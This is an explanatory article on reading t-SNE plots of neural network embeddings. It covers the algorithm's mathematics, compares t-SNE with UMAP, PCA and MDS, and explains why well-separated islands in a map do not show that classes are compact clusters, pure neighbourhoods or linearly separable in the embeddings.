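# What t-SNE plots of learned embeddings show, and whether they indicate class separability

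## What is a t-SNE plot of a network's embeddings, and how is it computed?

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) is a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a scatter plot in the plane. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced it in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, and researchers in biology, linguistics and machine learning have since made it a standard way of looking at data with too many dimensions to plot. In machine learning the data are often the internal vectors of a neural network, and the question is usually whether the network has learned to tell certain kinds of input apart.

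A trained network processes an input, such as a photograph, layer by layer, and each layer outputs a list of numbers. The list at a chosen layer is the input's embedding. It may have several hundred or several thousand entries, and inputs that resemble one another in ways that mattered during training tend to have embeddings that lie close together. Van der Maaten and Hinton called the two-dimensional t-SNE plot a map, which distinguishes it from the embeddings used to compute it, but many later papers use "embedding" for both.

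To make a t-SNE plot, a researcher usually picks one layer, often the last before the output, passes a few thousand inputs through the network and stores the layer's vector for each. Researchers often reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions before running t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton used principal component analysis to reduce theirs to 30, and the documentation of scikit-learn's *TSNE*, a widely used implementation, suggests about 50 when the original number is very high. t-SNE then gives each vector a position in the plane. The researcher colours each point by its class label, such as "cat" or "sports news", which t-SNE does not use to place the points.

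Because t-SNE doesn't use the labels, any separation of the colours into islands seems to come from the embeddings. Authors therefore present the map as evidence of a good representation, sometimes beside a messier map from a rival model. This reasoning requires colours that come from a source independent of the map. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) mapped 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, each a 768-dimensional vector from a language model, and found groups for topics such as video games and mathematics. They took their colours from a clustering algorithm run on one of the maps, and they warn that such colours only annotate what the map already shows.

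Van der Maaten and Hinton's 2008 paper set the pattern for judging class separation from a t-SNE map, though its inputs were raw pixels rather than a network's embeddings. They mapped 6,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and described the separation between the ten digit classes as almost perfect. Sammon mapping, an older method, separated only the 0s, 1s and 7s from the other digits, and only partly. The paper also tested a variant of t-SNE that used all 60,000 digits. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest point had an error rate of 5.13% on the resulting map, compared with 5.75% on the original 784 pixel values.

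### Affinities between embeddings

t-SNE starts by replacing distances with affinities, numbers that express how strongly two points count as neighbours. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the embeddings and $r_{ij}$ the distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$. Around each $x_i$ the method centres a Gaussian bell curve of width $\sigma_i$, the bandwidth, and computes

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq i} w_{ik}}, \qquad w_{ij} = e^{-r_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}, \qquad p_{i|i} = 0.$$

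This is the probability of drawing $x_j$ when choosing one neighbour of $x_i$ at random, with each neighbour weighted by the height of the curve at its position. The probabilities for each $i$ add up to 1.

For a point with only three neighbours, at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, and a bandwidth of 1, the exponentials are $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$, $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and $e^{-4.5} = 0.011$, which sum to 0.753. Dividing each by the sum gives affinities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The third neighbour is three times as far away as the nearest and has roughly a fiftieth of its affinity. In a real data set, almost all pairs have affinities so close to zero that only a point's near neighbours matter.

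The user does not set the bandwidths. The user sets one number for the whole data set, the perplexity, and t-SNE finds a bandwidth for each point that produces it. Perplexity is

$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i},$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread. A point that divides its affinity equally among $k$ neighbours has a perplexity of exactly $k$, so the number works as a smooth count of neighbours. In the small example the entropy is 0.79 bits and the perplexity about 1.7: there are three neighbours on paper, but the nearest dominates. Perplexity rises steadily with the bandwidth, which makes a simple binary search sufficient. Had the user asked for a perplexity of 2, the search would have widened the curve to $\sigma \approx 1.16$ and shifted the affinities to about 0.73, 0.24 and 0.04.

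In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) describe perplexity as a guess about how many close neighbours each point has. Van der Maaten and Hinton gave 5 to 50 as its typical range and thought the results fairly robust within it; scikit-learn's default is 30. Wattenberg and colleagues found its effect more complicated and advised making several maps at different perplexities.

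Because every point gets its own bandwidth, t-SNE discards absolute scale. If all the distances in the example doubled, the search would double $\sigma_i$ and find the same three affinities. Points in sparse and dense regions therefore have similar affinities to their neighbors, which is why two clusters came out about the same size when Wattenberg and colleagues mapped them, even though one was ten times as spread out as the other.

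The affinity of $x_i$ for $x_j$ generally differs from that of $x_j$ for $x_i$, since the bandwidths differ. t-SNE averages the two:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

The $p_{ij}$ sum to 1. The averaging also ensures that outliers influence the map, because each point's affinities sum to more than $1/(2n)$. Under a single shared bandwidth, a point far from all the others would have almost no affinity with any of them, and its position in the map would hardly affect the result.

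### From affinities to positions

The map needs affinities of its own, and here t-SNE uses a different curve. For map points $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in the plane,

$$q_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq l} s_{kl}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2}.$$

The function $1/(1+d^2)$ is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the "t" in the name. It falls off far more slowly than a Gaussian, and van der Maaten and Hinton chose it to deal with what they called the crowding problem, which arises because a plane has much less room than a high-dimensional space. For example, eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the available volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions and by 4 in two. An earlier method, SNE, used Gaussians in both the original space and the map. This produced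 many weak attractions between moderately distant points, which together pulled the map inward and closed the gaps between natural clusters.

The small example shows the effect of the slow fall-off. The three neighbours were at distances 1, 2 and 3 in the data. Suppose the nearest sits at distance 1 in the map. To reproduce the ratios between the three affinities, the other two would have to sit at 1.6 and 2.2 with SNE's Gaussian, but at 2.8 and 10.4 with the Student curve. In a full map every other pair also affects the layout, so the points don't end up at exactly these distances, but moderate distances in the data generally become large ones in the map, which is one source of exaggerated gaps.

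t-SNE then looks for the layout whose $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$ as closely as possible, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of mismatch:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

The loss is asymmetric. A pair with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.001$ in the map adds 0.023 to it. A pair with $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.01$ contributes a slightly negative term and raises the loss only indirectly, because the map's probabilities sum to 1 and a higher $q$ for this pair leaves less for the others. The loss therefore penalizes a layout heavily for separating neighbours and only lightly for placing dissimilar points close together.

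Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, write the same loss in a form that makes the mechanics plainer. Up to a constant that depends only on the data, it equals

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log\left(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2\right) + \log \sum_{k \neq l} \frac{1}{1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2}.$$

The left-hand sum includes only pairs with some affinity and is smallest when all map points coincide. The right-hand term falls whenever any two points move apart, whatever their affinity. A t-SNE map balances the two terms.

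### Gradient descent and the starting layout

No formula gives the best layout, so t-SNE begins with some arrangement of the points and improves it step by step. The gradient of the loss, which determines each step, splits into the same two parts. With $s_{ij}$ as above and $\nabla_i C$ for the gradient with respect to $y_i$,

$$\nabla_i C = 4\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}\, p_{ij}\, (y_i - y_j) \;-\; 4\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}\, q_{ij}\, (y_i - y_j).$$

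Each step moves $y_i$ against this gradient. The first sum pulls it towards the points with which it has high affinity, and the second pushes it away from every other point. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, compare the points to physical particles that all repel one another while each attracts its nearest neighbours. These forces do not depend on class labels. A group forms in the map when a set of points have most of their affinity with one another.

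Practical implementations use early exaggeration, which multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a factor $\alpha$ greater than 1 during the first part of the run, so that attraction outweighs repulsion. Points with high mutual affinity contract into tight clusters, and the empty space between the clusters lets them move past one another into a better overall arrangement. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, and scikit-learn now uses 12 for the first 250. After that, $\alpha$ returns to 1 and the clusters expand.

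The starting layout matters because gradient descent on the loss can stop at many different layouts. Haridas and Murray argue, assuming two conjectures, that the loss has infinitely many distinct critical points (layouts where the gradient is zero) when the data are distributed evenly around a centre. They also observed that a layout with a lower loss can represent the clusters less well. Van der Maaten and Hinton started from random positions very close together, and different runs could produce different maps. They considered this a tolerable weakness because the quality varied little between runs.

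Kobak and Berens found that a random start makes the large-scale layout of a t-SNE map unreliable. They drew 15,500 points from fifteen round Gaussian clusters in 50 dimensions, arranged in three families. Default t-SNE displayed the fifteen clusters well, but their positions relative to one another depended mostly on the random seed. The map preserved a 0.23 share of each cluster's four nearest clusters, compared with 1.00 for principal component analysis. It preserved a 0.13 share of each point's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.00 for principal component analysis. Starting t-SNE from the first two principal components improved the large-scale layout without hurting the neighbourhoods, and it removed the dependence on a seed. This has been the default in scikit-learn since version 1.2. Older figures often come from random starts, and their captions seldom include the starting method.

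### UMAP, PCA and multidimensional scaling

UMAP is the main alternative to t-SNE. The method in *UMAP* (2018) links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours with weights $\exp(-\max(0, d - \rho_i)/\sigma_i)$, where $d$ is the distance to the neighbour, $\rho_i$ is the distance to the closest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ is chosen so that the weights sum to $\log_2 k$. It merges the two weights for each pair, computes a starting layout from the neighbour graph, then pulls linked points together while pushing each point away from a random sample of others. The user sets $k$, which plays the role of perplexity, and a minimum distance that controls how tightly points can pack. UMAP has no equivalent of the global sum in t-SNE's $q_{ij}$. Its stated objective is a cross-entropy between the weights in the original space and those in the map. In *On UMAP's true loss function*, Damrich and Hamprecht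 (2021) derived the loss that the sampling scheme minimises on average and found far weaker repulsion than the published formula implies. For 10,000 points, 15 neighbours and five random samples per link, their expression gives a typical pair a repulsive weight of about 0.002, compared with nearly 1 in the published loss. As a result, groups in a UMAP map are more compact than in a t-SNE map of the same data.

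UMAP also had a reputation for preserving large-scale layout better than t-SNE. In experiments summarised in the survey *Statistical embedding* (2021), Kobak and Linderman traced the difference to the starting layout. Both methods did badly with random starts and well with informative ones. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) offers a theoretical reason, namely that the updates are local and cannot recover a global arrangement missing from the starting layout.

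Principal component analysis (PCA) is much older and simpler than t-SNE. It finds the two perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most and projects every point onto them, with no perplexity setting or random start. A projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two groups with a gap between them in a PCA map are at least that far apart in the embeddings. But the map loses any variation along the remaining directions. In the Wikipedia example of de Bodt and colleagues, the first two components carried 6.6% of the variance, and the topics overlapped in the PCA map.

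Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places the points so that distances in the map match distances in the data, both large and small. The classical version, applied to Euclidean distances, gives the same result as PCA. A metric version adjusts the positions directly to reduce the mismatch, and a non-metric version tries to preserve only the order of the distances. MDS suits data with real large-scale structure. It tends to work poorly on embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, because the distances between points are all rather similar and no two-dimensional arrangement can reproduce them. De Bodt and colleagues got an even fuzzier picture of the Wikipedia paragraphs from MDS than from PCA.

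### What theory guarantees for well-clustered data

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE does what its users hope in one favourable case, that of tight, well-separated clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, assume that any two points in the same cluster of size $m$ have an affinity of at least $1/(10nm)$. They also assume that the map starts in a very small square, and that the exaggeration factor $\alpha$ and the step size $h$ satisfy

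$$\frac{1}{100} \le \alpha h \sum_{j \text{ in same cluster}} p_{ij} \le \frac{9}{10}.$$

Under early exaggeration, each cluster's image in the map then shrinks exponentially fast until its diameter is at most a constant times $h\left(\alpha \sum_{j \text{ in other clusters}} p_{ij} + 1/n\right)$. The bound is small only if points have almost no affinity with other clusters, so the clusters must already be well separated in the data. The usual settings ($\alpha = 12$, $h = 200$) meet the condition up to roughly 20,000 points.

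Shrinking alone does not make a good map, since two clusters could shrink onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger considered that extremely unlikely from a random start but did not prove it. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) supplied a proof in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* by following the centre of each cluster and showing that the centres stay apart while the clusters contract. By their strict criterion, a map succeeds only if any two points in a cluster are at most half as far from each other as either is from any point outside it.

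The data must satisfy two conditions, whose strictness depends on a parameter $\gamma$. First, each cluster $\ell$ must be "round", meaning that the squared distances between its points concentrate around one value $b_\ell$. None may be below $b_\ell/(1+\gamma)$, and each point must have at least 51% of its cluster within squared distance $b_\ell$. Second, every squared distance between points in two different clusters must be at least $(1 + \gamma \log n)$ times the larger of the clusters' $b$ values. If the clusters are also not too small and the settings are suitable, early exaggeration produces a full separation with probability at least 0.99 over the random start.

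t-SNE can provably separate round Gaussian clouds of equal spread when their centres are about $d^{1/4}$ standard deviations apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The radius of each cloud is about $d^{1/2}$ standard deviations, so the centres can be much closer together than the clouds are wide. For $d = 768$, the two distances are about 5 and 28 standard deviations. A two-dimensional linear projection generally cannot separate clouds this close together.

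The guarantee requires far fewer than $n^{1/5}$ clusters. For 60,000 points, $n^{1/5}$ is about 9, so the ten digits of MNIST fall outside it. It also requires an $\alpha$ well above $k^2\sqrt{n}\log n$ and well below $n$. For two clusters and 10,000 points, these bounds are about 3,700 and 10,000, whereas practitioners use 12. The guarantee also covers only the map at the end of early exaggeration. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, point out that all the theory in this line has the same gap between the $\alpha$ it requires and the $\alpha$ used in practice, and in their simulations the map changed considerably once exaggeration stopped. They also proved that if all the points are equally far apart, the layout with the lowest possible loss puts every point in the same place. Successful t-SNE maps may therefore depend more on where the descent stops than on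 the loss itself.

Outside the favourable conditions, t-SNE may or may not reveal clusters. Haridas and Murray cite 2021 work by Yang and colleagues in which t-SNE failed to reveal the clusters in real data sets that cluster well but violate the assumptions of Arora and colleagues. Changing the perplexity or the optimisation algorithm did not help.

The theorems also concern clusters, which are based on distances, whereas the colours in a figure show classes, which are based on labels. The two can differ harmlessly. In van der Maaten and Hinton's map of 400 photographs of 40 people, each person was one class, but some people's photographs formed two clusters by pixel distance. This was usually because the person faced another way or wore glasses in some of the pictures.

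Most importantly, the guarantees are that groups will appear in the map if the embeddings form round clusters far enough apart. A reader of the plot reasons in the other direction, from groups in the map to clusters in the embeddings. Linderman and Steinerberger suggested that $k$ groups in a strongly exaggerated map imply $k$ clusters in the data, but their argument starts from data already known to be clustered, and whether embeddings are clustered is often uncertain.

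When a t-SNE map shows separate groups, each in its own colour, readers commonly conclude that the classes are separable in the embeddings, meaning that some rule applied to the vectors could tell the classes apart on new inputs. When the colours overlap or the map is a single cloud, they often conclude that the classes are not separable and that the network has not learned to distinguish them.

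## What does it mean for classes to be separable?

Separability can mean any of three properties of embeddings. The first is that the classes form compact clusters that are far apart. The second is that points have nearest neighbours of their own class, whatever the shape of the class as a whole. The third is that a linear rule, which draws a flat boundary through the space, assigns new inputs to the right class. Very tight and distant clusters have all three properties, and a t-SNE map of clean, single-coloured islands suggests this case. But embeddings can have the second or third property without such clusters, so each property needs its own score. The scores below apply to the embeddings, and separate measures assess how faithfully a map reproduces them.

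### Compact clusters and the silhouette score

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed the usual score for compact and distant groups. For a point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group. Let $b(i)$ be its average distance to the members of the nearest other group, meaning the group for which this average is smallest. The point's silhouette value is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}},$$

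and the silhouette score of a data set is the mean over all its points. A point that is on average 2 away from its own group and 8 away from the next has a value of 0.75. A value near 0 means that the point lies about equally far from both groups, and a negative value means that it is closer on average to the other one.

Rousseeuw's example used Belgian students' ratings of how different twelve countries were from one another. The best division into two groups had an average silhouette of 0.28. It put India with four communist countries, and India's own silhouette was −0.04. Three groups gave an average of 0.33, the highest for any number of groups.

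Rousseeuw designed the silhouette score for groups that a clustering algorithm had found. Researchers now often use class labels in place of the algorithm's groups, as in *The Rashomon Effect for Visualizing High-Dimensional Data* (2026), which treats classes as "proxy clusters" when scoring maps. *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* finds the score unreliable for one such use in biology, judging how well a method has merged several data sets.

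A silhouette score computed from class labels can be low because a class consists of several groups. Zhang, Zhong and Yuan (2019), in *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms*, generated points in the plane so that one class formed a single group and the other formed two. The silhouette score was 0.608 when the points were grouped by class and 0.746 when they were split into the three visible groups.

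The effect grows with the number of pieces. Suppose each of two classes consists of ten tight groups of 100 points, with points in the same group about 1 apart and any two groups 10 apart, which is possible in 19 or more dimensions. Nine tenths of a point's own class then lies in other groups, so its average distance to its own class is about 9.1, compared with 10 to the other class. The silhouette score by class is 0.09, while the same points scored as twenty clusters would get 0.9. Yet every point's 99 nearest neighbours belong to its own class, and a flat boundary divides the two classes. Real classes can split more mildly. In van der Maaten and Hinton's face data, some people's photographs formed two clusters.

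Rousseeuw's averages also work best for compact, roughly spherical groups. Suppose two classes form concentric rings in a plane, with radii 1 and 3. Points on the outer ring are on average 3.8 from each other but only 3.1 from points on the inner ring. Their silhouette value is therefore about −0.19, as if they had the wrong label, even though the rings are 2 apart.

### Pure neighbourhoods

Neighbour purity depends only on what is close to each point. It is the share of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours that have the same label as that point, averaged over all points. Some authors call it neighbourhood hit, as in *MAPLE* (2026). With $k = 1$ it is Thornton's index. Acevedo, Ciucci and colleagues (2019) compared it and five other older indices with their own in *Measuring group-separability in geometrical space for evaluation of pattern recognition*.

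A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts each point's label by a vote among the same neighbours. Its accuracy can be much higher than the purity, because the correct label only needs the most votes. If 70% of every point's neighbours share its class, purity is 0.7 and accuracy is 1.

Purity should be compared with its value under random mixing, which is about 0.5 for two equal classes and about 0.1 for ten equal classes. If one of two classes holds 90% of the points, random mixing gives 0.82, so a purity that looks high may be no better than chance.

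The score also depends on $k$, and it can be high even when a class is split into separate groups. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) measures purity and connectedness separately, on the neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds from the data. Its precision is neighbour purity with each neighbour weighted by its affinity. Its recall, in the most lenient form, reaches 1 only if a chain of same-class neighbours connects each point to every other member of its class.

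On three well-separated clusters of 50 points each, precision was perfect at perplexity 2, but recall was very low. Each class had split into many small groups with no links between them. At perplexity 5, both precision and recall were perfect. At perplexity 149, with 150 points in all, precision fell to 0.37 because most of the affinity went to points of other classes.

The same split between precision and recall appeared in a real dataset of 19,029 nerve-fibre paths from the brain, labelled by bundle. In UMAP's graph, built with the default of 15 neighbours, almost every point had very high precision, but one large class had a recall of about 0. Its points were surrounded by others of the same class, but in patches that the graph did not connect.

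### Classes that a linear rule can divide

A linear rule scores an embedding $x$ by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates and adding a constant, $w \cdot x + c$. The sign of the score decides between two classes. If there are more, each class has its own score, and the rule picks the class with the highest. A linear probe is a linear rule trained on a network's embeddings while the network stays fixed. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to follow a network's progress from layer to layer. In their experiments, linear separability rose steadily with depth.

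*Sparsity-Probe* (2021) defines two sets as linearly separable when their convex hulls do not intersect. (The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all.) The concentric rings are not linearly separable, because the inner ring lies entirely within the hull of the outer. If the rings have equal numbers of points, the best straight line classifies only about 70% of them correctly. But the rule "outside radius 2" classifies every point correctly, and with enough points on each ring, neighbour purity is perfect. Adding the squared radius as a third coordinate would make the classes linearly separable. Low linear-probe accuracy therefore does not show that the network has lost the distinction between the classes.

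Classes can also be linearly separable without a gap between them. If points are spread evenly over a square, with the left half labelled A and the right half B, a vertical line divides the classes without error, but the data contain no clusters. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares linear probes with a density-based clustering method on real networks, and notes that a probe can divide the data even where the density is uniform, whereas the clustering method detects groups only if sparse regions lie between them.

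Something similar happens with people's heights and weights. In a sample of 400 people, Zhang and colleagues found that men and women overlapped so much that a density-based algorithm put all but two points into one cluster. An algorithm required to split the same data into two clusters, in effect with a straight line, still matched the sex labels for roughly 88% of the people, judging by the agreement score they report.

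Linear separability also differs from the other two properties in that it does not depend on how each axis is scaled. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, measure it by requiring a boundary to keep every member of one class on one side, then finding the fewest members of other classes that can be left on that side, relative to the size of the first class. The measure is 1 when that number is zero, meaning the classes are linearly separable. They proved that no invertible linear transformation of the embeddings, such as a rotation, a stretch or a shear, changes its value. Stretching one axis can raise or lower the silhouette score and neighbour purity, because it changes how compact a class is and which points are nearest to one another.

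### Why the score must come from unseen inputs

All of this assumes that the rule works on inputs it has not seen. In a high-dimensional space, a linear rule can fit its own training points whatever their labels. Suppose 400 embeddings with 2,000 coordinates each are labeled by coin toss. A linear rule fits these labels if its 2,000 weights satisfy 400 equations, $w \cdot x_i = 1$ for heads and $w \cdot x_i = -1$ for tails. A solution exists if the points are linearly independent, as randomly scattered points almost surely are.

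Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, and again in a well-known paper of 1965, counted the possibilities exactly. In the notation of Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, the number of ways of labelling $p$ points in $N$ dimensions that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

$$C(p, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \binom{p-1}{i}.$$

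The points must be in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. The proof adds the points one at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points remains separable with at least one label for the new point. Either label works if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because shifting that boundary slightly can put the point on either side.

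When $p \le N$, the formula gives $2^p$, so every possible labelling is separable. This holds, for example, for 400 points in 2,000 dimensions. With 4,000 points in the same space, exactly half of the labellings are separable, and the share drops sharply around that number, from about 99.9% at 3,800 points to about 0.1% at 4,200. Cover therefore gave a linear rule a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight.

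The same argument explains why separating the training points does not determine how to classify new ones. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries both separate the training points but put the new point on different sides. With fewer training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous.

In-sample separation is common. *RAPTOR* (2026) trained a linear classifier on a small labelled sample of embeddings from each of 28 layers of a language model, for each of six data sets. The classifier reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases (90.5%). This can happen merely because the embeddings have many dimensions, so the result alone doesn't show that a layer encodes the label.

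Cover's result concerns random labels, and he set aside the possibility that points cluster by category. *Curse of dimensionality*, a post on the pattern recognition blog 37steps, argues that the assumption that all labellings are equally probable never holds in practice and makes the theory almost useless for the field. The objection is fair if one takes the theorem as a prediction that classifiers will fail. For interpreting a probe, the theorem shows only that a perfect training score is meaningless without other evidence.

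The remedy is to score the rule on inputs not used in training. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, the researcher divides the data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. With coin-toss labels, the accuracy on the test parts would be about 50%.

### Two classes in 2,000 dimensions

A simple case shows how far the three properties can diverge. The numbers that follow are calculated from standard facts about Gaussian distributions, not taken from a published experiment. Each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud in 2,000 dimensions, with variance 1 along every coordinate, and the two centres are 10 apart.

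Consider distances first. Two points of the same class differ in each coordinate by a random amount with variance 2, so their squared distance is about $2 \times 2{,}000 = 4{,}000$ and their distance about 63.2. For two points from different classes, the gap between the centres adds $10^2 = 100$ to the squared distance, which makes 4,100, or a distance of 64.0. The silhouette score is therefore

$$\frac{64.03 - 63.25}{64.03} \approx 0.012.$$

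By this score the classes are barely distinguishable from a single cloud.

Projecting every point onto the line through the two centres leaves each class with a standard deviation of 1 and the centres still 10 apart. A flat boundary halfway between the centres is 5 standard deviations from each. A point falls on the wrong side with probability $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, or about 1 in 3.5 million.

This result also holds when the true centres have to be estimated from data. Suppose a researcher averages 200 points from each class and assigns new points to the nearer average. The averages are slightly off in all 2,000 dimensions, which tilts the boundary, but the error rate on new points is still only about three in a million. If someone shuffled the labels of the same 400 points, a linear rule could still separate the training set perfectly, but it would do no better than chance on new points.

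Neighbour purity falls in between. From any one point, the squared distances to its own class have a standard deviation of about 110, and those to the other class are on average 100 larger, so the two distributions overlap heavily. But the 30 nearest neighbours, a number chosen to match scikit-learn's default perplexity, come from the lower tail, where that difference has a larger relative effect. About 13% of the point's own class is close enough to be among them, compared with just over 2% of the other. That makes 25 or 26 neighbours from its own class, a purity of about 85% where chance would give 50%. A majority vote of the 30 classifies nearly every point correctly. The single nearest neighbour is from the wrong class a little less than one time in ten, which is still a far higher error rate than the linear rule's.

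The difference comes from the number of dimensions, which is the only setting that changes between the table's rows. The centres stay 10 apart, the sample stays at 400 points, and the best linear rule has exactly the same error rate in every row.

| Dimensions | Average distance within a class | Average distance between classes | Silhouette score | Purity of 30 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
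| 1 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 0.89 | 100% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 10.9 | 0.60 | 100% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 0.18 | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 63.2 | 64.0 | 0.012 | 85% |

Each coordinate unrelated to the classes adds about 2 to every squared distance, both within and between classes. As the number of these coordinates grows, the ratio of within-class to between-class distance approaches 1 and the silhouette score approaches 0. A linear rule can give these coordinates zero weight, but ordinary Euclidean distance weights all coordinates equally.

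Conversely, multiplying the coordinate along the line between the centres by 20 raises the silhouette score from 0.012 to about 0.67 and neighbour purity to practically 100%. This leaves linear separability unchanged, by the invariance that Wei and colleagues proved, and the best linear rule still misclassifies one point in 3.5 million. Embeddings can therefore cluster weakly even when a linear rule separates their classes very well, and a network could make them cluster strongly with a single linear layer that adds no information about the classes.

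## Why can t-SNE draw gaps that the data barely contain?

Weakly clustered embeddings can produce a t-SNE map with wide, empty gaps. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions. Any two of these points are nearly the same distance apart, yet t-SNE placed them in two separate groups. Much of the effect comes from the affinities, which depend only on the differences between squared distances, so any amount that all the squared distances share has no effect on the map.

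### A constant that cancels

Suppose every squared distance grows by the same amount $C$. The weight of $x_j$ as a neighbour of $x_i$ becomes

$$e^{-(r_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2} = e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-r_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}.$$

The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ is the same for every neighbour of $x_i$, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator of $p_{j|i}$. The affinities and their entropy are therefore unchanged at any given bandwidth, and the search for the bandwidth that gives the requested perplexity ends at the same $\sigma_i$.

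Very different distances can produce the same affinities, as the point with three neighbours at squared distances 1, 4 and 9 shows. The second row of the table adds 100 to each squared distance, which leaves the affinities unchanged. The third row divides the original squared distances by 100 and then adds 1. The affinities are again unchanged, because the bandwidth shrinks along with the distances.

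| Squared distances | Distances | Bandwidth | Affinities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 |
| 101, 104, 109 | 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 | 1 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 |
| 1.01, 1.04, 1.09 | 1.005, 1.020, 1.044 | 0.1 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 |

The third neighbour is three times as far away as the nearest in the original data but about 4% farther in the other two rows, and t-SNE can't distinguish these cases.

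Real points with such distances always exist. We can construct them by adding a separate axis for each point and moving the point a distance $\sqrt{C/2}$ along it, while every other point stays at 0 on that axis. The squared distance between any two points then grows by $C/2 + C/2 = C$. Bergam and colleagues prove that $n$ points never need more than $n-1$ dimensions for this.

As $C$ grows relative to the original distances, the data approach a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. Verma's *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)* gives an example with three points. With 5, 10 and 10 treated as their squared distances, adding 10,000 to each and dividing by 10,000 gives 1.0005, 1.0010 and 1.0010. The new triangle is nearly equilateral but has the same affinities as the original.

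### Weakly clustered data behind a well-clustered map

Bergam and colleagues used this cancellation to prove a theorem about the silhouette score. For any data set divided into groups with a score of $s$, and any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is another data set with the same number of points whose score for the same groups is $\epsilon s$. At every perplexity, t-SNE has the same stationary maps for both data sets. These are the layouts with zero gradient, where the descent can stop. To prove this, they add a gradually increasing constant to the squared distances. The affinities stay the same, but the score moves continuously from $s$ towards 0, so it passes through every value in between.

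An extreme case makes the numbers easy to follow. Put half of the points at one spot and half at another, one unit away. The silhouette score is 1, the highest possible, and a map consisting of two spots at a suitable distance reproduces the affinities exactly. Now add $C$ to every squared distance. Points in the same half are $\sqrt{C}$ apart and points in different halves $\sqrt{1+C}$, so the score is

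$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{C}{1+C}}.$$

That is 0.29 for $C = 1$, 0.05 for $C = 10$ and 0.01 for $C = 50$. The two-spot map is still the best possible map in every case, with a silhouette score of 1. A reader therefore cannot infer from a perfectly clustered map how strongly the data cluster. Bergam and colleagues proved the same for two other common cluster indices.

They also built such a data set, the "impostor", from PBMC3k, a standard collection of gene-activity profiles from 2,638 blood cells, already reduced to 50 dimensions. They scaled the squared distances between cells so that the largest equaled a small number $\epsilon$, added 1 to all of them, and used classical multidimensional scaling to find coordinates with those squared distances. Every squared distance in the impostor therefore lies between 1 and $1 + \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the two most distant cells would be at most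 5% farther apart than the two closest. The t-SNE maps of the original and the impostor are practically indistinguishable, although the impostor's silhouette score is far lower.

The impostor keeps each cell's nearest neighbours in the same order, because adding a constant and rescaling never changes the order of the distances. Neighbour purity and the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier are therefore identical in the two data sets. The theorem undermines the inference that islands in the map are compact, distant clusters in the embeddings, but points on an island may still be one another's nearest neighbours.

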